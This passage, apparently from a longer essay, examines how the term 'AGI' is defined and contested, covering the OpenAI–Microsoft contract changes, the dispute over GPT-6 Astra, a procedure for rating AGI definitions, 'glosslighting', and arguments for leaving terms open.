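The April 2026 announcement never mentions AGI. It makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from this wording that the clause no longer applied. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later supported that reading when he told journalists in September that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

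The public record contains two revisions and some reported tension, but no formal declaration of AGI and no explanation of why the companies changed the terms. The April amendment also changed the licence and the cloud arrangements, so ordinary commercial reasons could explain all the changes. The companies replaced a disputed word with dates and a cap, much as Chalmers recommends for verbal disputes.

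### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The public dispute began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

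Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus also objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had made a similar claim in March, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, and TechSpot notes that he has also called the milestone senseless.

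The answer depends on the standard.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| The Charter's definition | nobody has shown that it does |
| The reported $100 billion profit test | unknown |
| Brockman's personal judgement | yes |
| Marcus's ten requirements | no; he says it meets one or two |
| ARC Prize's judgement | ARC Prize sees real progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI |

The Charter's definition requires a system to do a wide range of work without constant direction. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of whole workflows. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of that test run by Artificial Analysis. Even a high score would not show that Astra meets the definition,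 because the test consists of separate tasks, not whole jobs.

Critics can also change the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

Much of this argument would disappear if nobody could use the term "AGI". Brockman and Marcus could both accept Astra's test scores but might still disagree about whether Astra can do most office jobs for months with little supervision. That is a question of fact that neither a puzzle benchmark nor a definition can answer. The dispute over who may announce that a scientific goal has been reached would also remain, and Marcus's complaint about a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" is mainly about that dispute.

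### Would a shared rule have settled either dispute?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for examining a definition of AGI before anyone uses it to judge a system. An evaluator rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Could competent people apply it as a test and get the same answer?
- Does it require ability across many domains, chosen in advance?
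- Does it specify whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Do earlier results remain comparable when the test changes?

The evaluator then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it or appeal, and who can change it. The evaluator doesn't score this part, and Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't combine the ratings into a total.

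The Charter's definition scores "partial" on all five criteria. A rival definition, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the main areas of human cognition, scores "high" on three and "partial" on two.

Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could hold if AGI required only good performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed if AGI required matching the adult's whole range of abilities, because the systems had poor long-term memory. There was too little evidence to judge the claim by the economic definition. The claim sounds strong because it uses the same well-educated adult as the demanding definition, but it requires systems to outperform that adult only on "many" tasks.

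Applying the procedure in 2019 would have exposed a weakness in the Microsoft partnership, because OpenAI apparently stood to gain from a verdict that only it could give. The 2025 panel partly corrected this. But the procedure doesn't determine which definition to use, and outsiders can't rate a definition that the companies keep secret. Aguilera Briones also excludes contractual triggers from the five ratings and applies only the second part to them.

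The procedure would not have settled the Astra dispute either. Huang gave no definition to rate, and a "spiritual concept" would get a low rating on the first criterion. Marcus's requirements could be rated, although the evaluator would have to record that they came from a bet. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which counted against the claim that AGI had arrived. Astra's two scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3 are much higher, but the procedure also doesn't specify which harness to use, and ARC Prize had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

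Aguilera Briones accepts that the procedure gives no verdict on any system. It is meant to make people argue openly over which definition should have authority. So far only its inventor has tested it, and nobody knows whether two evaluators would give the same ratings. For a decision to be binding, the parties would have to agree beforehand on the definition, the tests, the conditions, the judges and the date. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for judges, and the companies may have settled the other four points in private.

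### Inviting one meaning and defending another

LaCroix and colleagues think some ambiguity is useful to the people who create it. In strategic polysemy, a speaker benefits from more than one of a word's related meanings. They call the form they find in AI "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, lets the audience take it in the everyday sense, and retreats to the technical one when challenged.

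For example, a company might advertise an assistant as "aligned with human values", which parents take as a moral assurance. After the assistant gives a child dangerous advice, the company explains that "aligned" meant it had trained the model on people's ratings of its answers. The claim was true in the technical sense, but the company gained customers because they understood the word in its everyday sense.

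The title of a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues claims that a way of prompting language models "elicits reasoning" in them, but the text leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning.

LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" with two meanings. They first apply it to speakers who intend to convey different senses of a term. They later extend it to people who sincerely mean one sense, if misunderstanding is foreseeable and their institutions reward the ambiguity. The broader meaning, which can include habits, supports their claim that researchers are responsible for misunderstandings they could have predicted and avoided. But it doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead, which a regulator accusing a company of deliberate deception would need to prove.

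Comparing what a company tells different audiences could help show whether it uses an unclear term strategically or from habit. If it used the everyday sense of "AGI" in 60 of 100 statements to investors but in only 15 of 100 to regulators, habit alone would be a poor explanation. Researchers would have to compare statements on the same subject, since companies discuss different things with investors and regulators. Internal messages would be stronger evidence, especially if staff had warned that customers would misunderstand a word and managers kept it for that reason. Researchers could also offer a clear substitute that is just as short. People who benefit from the confusion should have more reason to resist the change than people who use the word from habit.

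Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amended Microsoft deal and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era. Because payments no longer depended on the term, OpenAI could use it more freely. But it had also just released a much stronger model, so the timing fits a sincere change of mind equally well. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the Microsoft contract still depended on it. He may have been lowering expectations before a negotiation, or just giving his opinion.

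Brockman's remarks don't quite fit the pattern of glosslighting. When journalists asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he retreated to a vaguer meaning rather than a technical one. He also admitted that the concept was fuzzy, which someone trying to hide the ambiguity would be unlikely to do.

### The case for leaving terms open

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer argued in 1989 that groups can work together well without agreeing on what their words mean. They studied a natural history museum in Berkeley whose director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution, whose patron wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and whose trappers wanted to be paid for animals. They could all use the same specimens, maps and forms for their own purposes. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are flexible enough for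 each group to adapt but stable enough for every group to recognise.

"Alignment" may work in the same way. Engineers, economists and lawyers can attend a conference on it and share data even though they work on different problems. If they had to agree on a definition first, the conference might never take place, or the most powerful field might impose its own meaning.

The museum also had strict procedures, however. The director told collectors exactly how to record where and when they had caught each animal, so the groups could disagree about the purpose of the collection and still trust the records. AI researchers can cooperate under a vague heading if they report their tests precisely, but the heading can't replace the report. (Even "boundary object" has shifted in meaning. Mansi and Riedl recommend boundary objects as a way to reach a shared understanding, such as the diagrams that helped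 Wikimedia's lawyers discuss a trademark policy with its users. Star and Griesemer were interested in cooperation without one.)

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave another reason to leave a term unsettled. He argued in 1956 that concepts such as democracy and art are "essentially contested". They express approval, and reasonable people weigh their several parts differently. Two people can know all the same facts about a country with free elections and extreme inequality and still disagree about how democratic it is. Gallie thought such arguments could be worth continuing because they can improve each side's understanding of the ideal.

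Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in "intelligence" but doesn't decide whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions. If AGI is essentially contested, further tests of Astra won't end the dispute, because people are also arguing about which human abilities matter. An official definition would then settle a question of values while appearing to settle a technical one. Some of the time people seem to waste arguing about the word would in fact be spent on that question of values.

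This is a good defence of AGI as a subject of public debate, but a weaker defence of using it as a condition in a contract. Courts apply contested words such as "reasonable" every day, but the law establishes who decides and on what evidence.

Diplomats have long used vague wording to reach agreement. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, without saying whether it agreed. The wording let the two governments improve relations while still disagreeing about Taiwan.

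Legislators agreed on a threshold in the EU AI Act for "cumulative" training compute without listing the operations to include, so the conflict moved to enforcement. The European Commission's counting rules are non-binding, and a company can still dispute them when the Commission enforces the threshold. The United States and China could leave their question unanswered for decades, but the Commission needs an answer for every model near the threshold.

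### Why cases don't add up to a total

None of the works on AGI or strategic polysemy described here estimates how much harm unclear terms have done. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such terms fuel hype and mislead the public, but don't measure either effect. The closest evidence they cite is a finding by Tully and colleagues that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. Companies may therefore profit from confusion, but the finding doesn't show what effect particular words have.

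Case reports can't fill this gap because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. For example, 20 reports might describe AI projects that failed after the partners used a key word differently. If those were the only failures among 1,000 projects with the same mismatch, the failure rate was 2%. If projects with clear terms also fail 2% of the time, the mismatch made no difference. If they fail only 0.5% of the time, the mismatch accounts for about 15 of the 20 failures. The reports would look the same in both cases, and they would also miss any misunderstanding that nobody noticed.

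Even in a well-documented case, nobody knows what would have happened with a clearer term. If OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI exactly in 2019, they might have avoided years of tension, or they might never have signed a deal. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion by October 2025, so if the deal required a vague definition, the benefit of that vagueness to Microsoft could be far larger than the cost of renegotiating.

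Researchers could measure some of the smaller effects of unclear terms with an experiment. They could give pairs of engineers and lawyers the same draft contract, with the key terms defined in half the copies, and ask each person to apply it to ten cases. Comparing the number of cases on which pairs disagreed, and the hours they needed to resolve them, with and without definitions would give an estimate of the effect per contract. To measure larger effects, researchers would have to compare real agreements, and the results would be harder to interpret because negotiators may leave a term vague when they already disagree. Those agreements would probably lead to more disputes even with clear terms.
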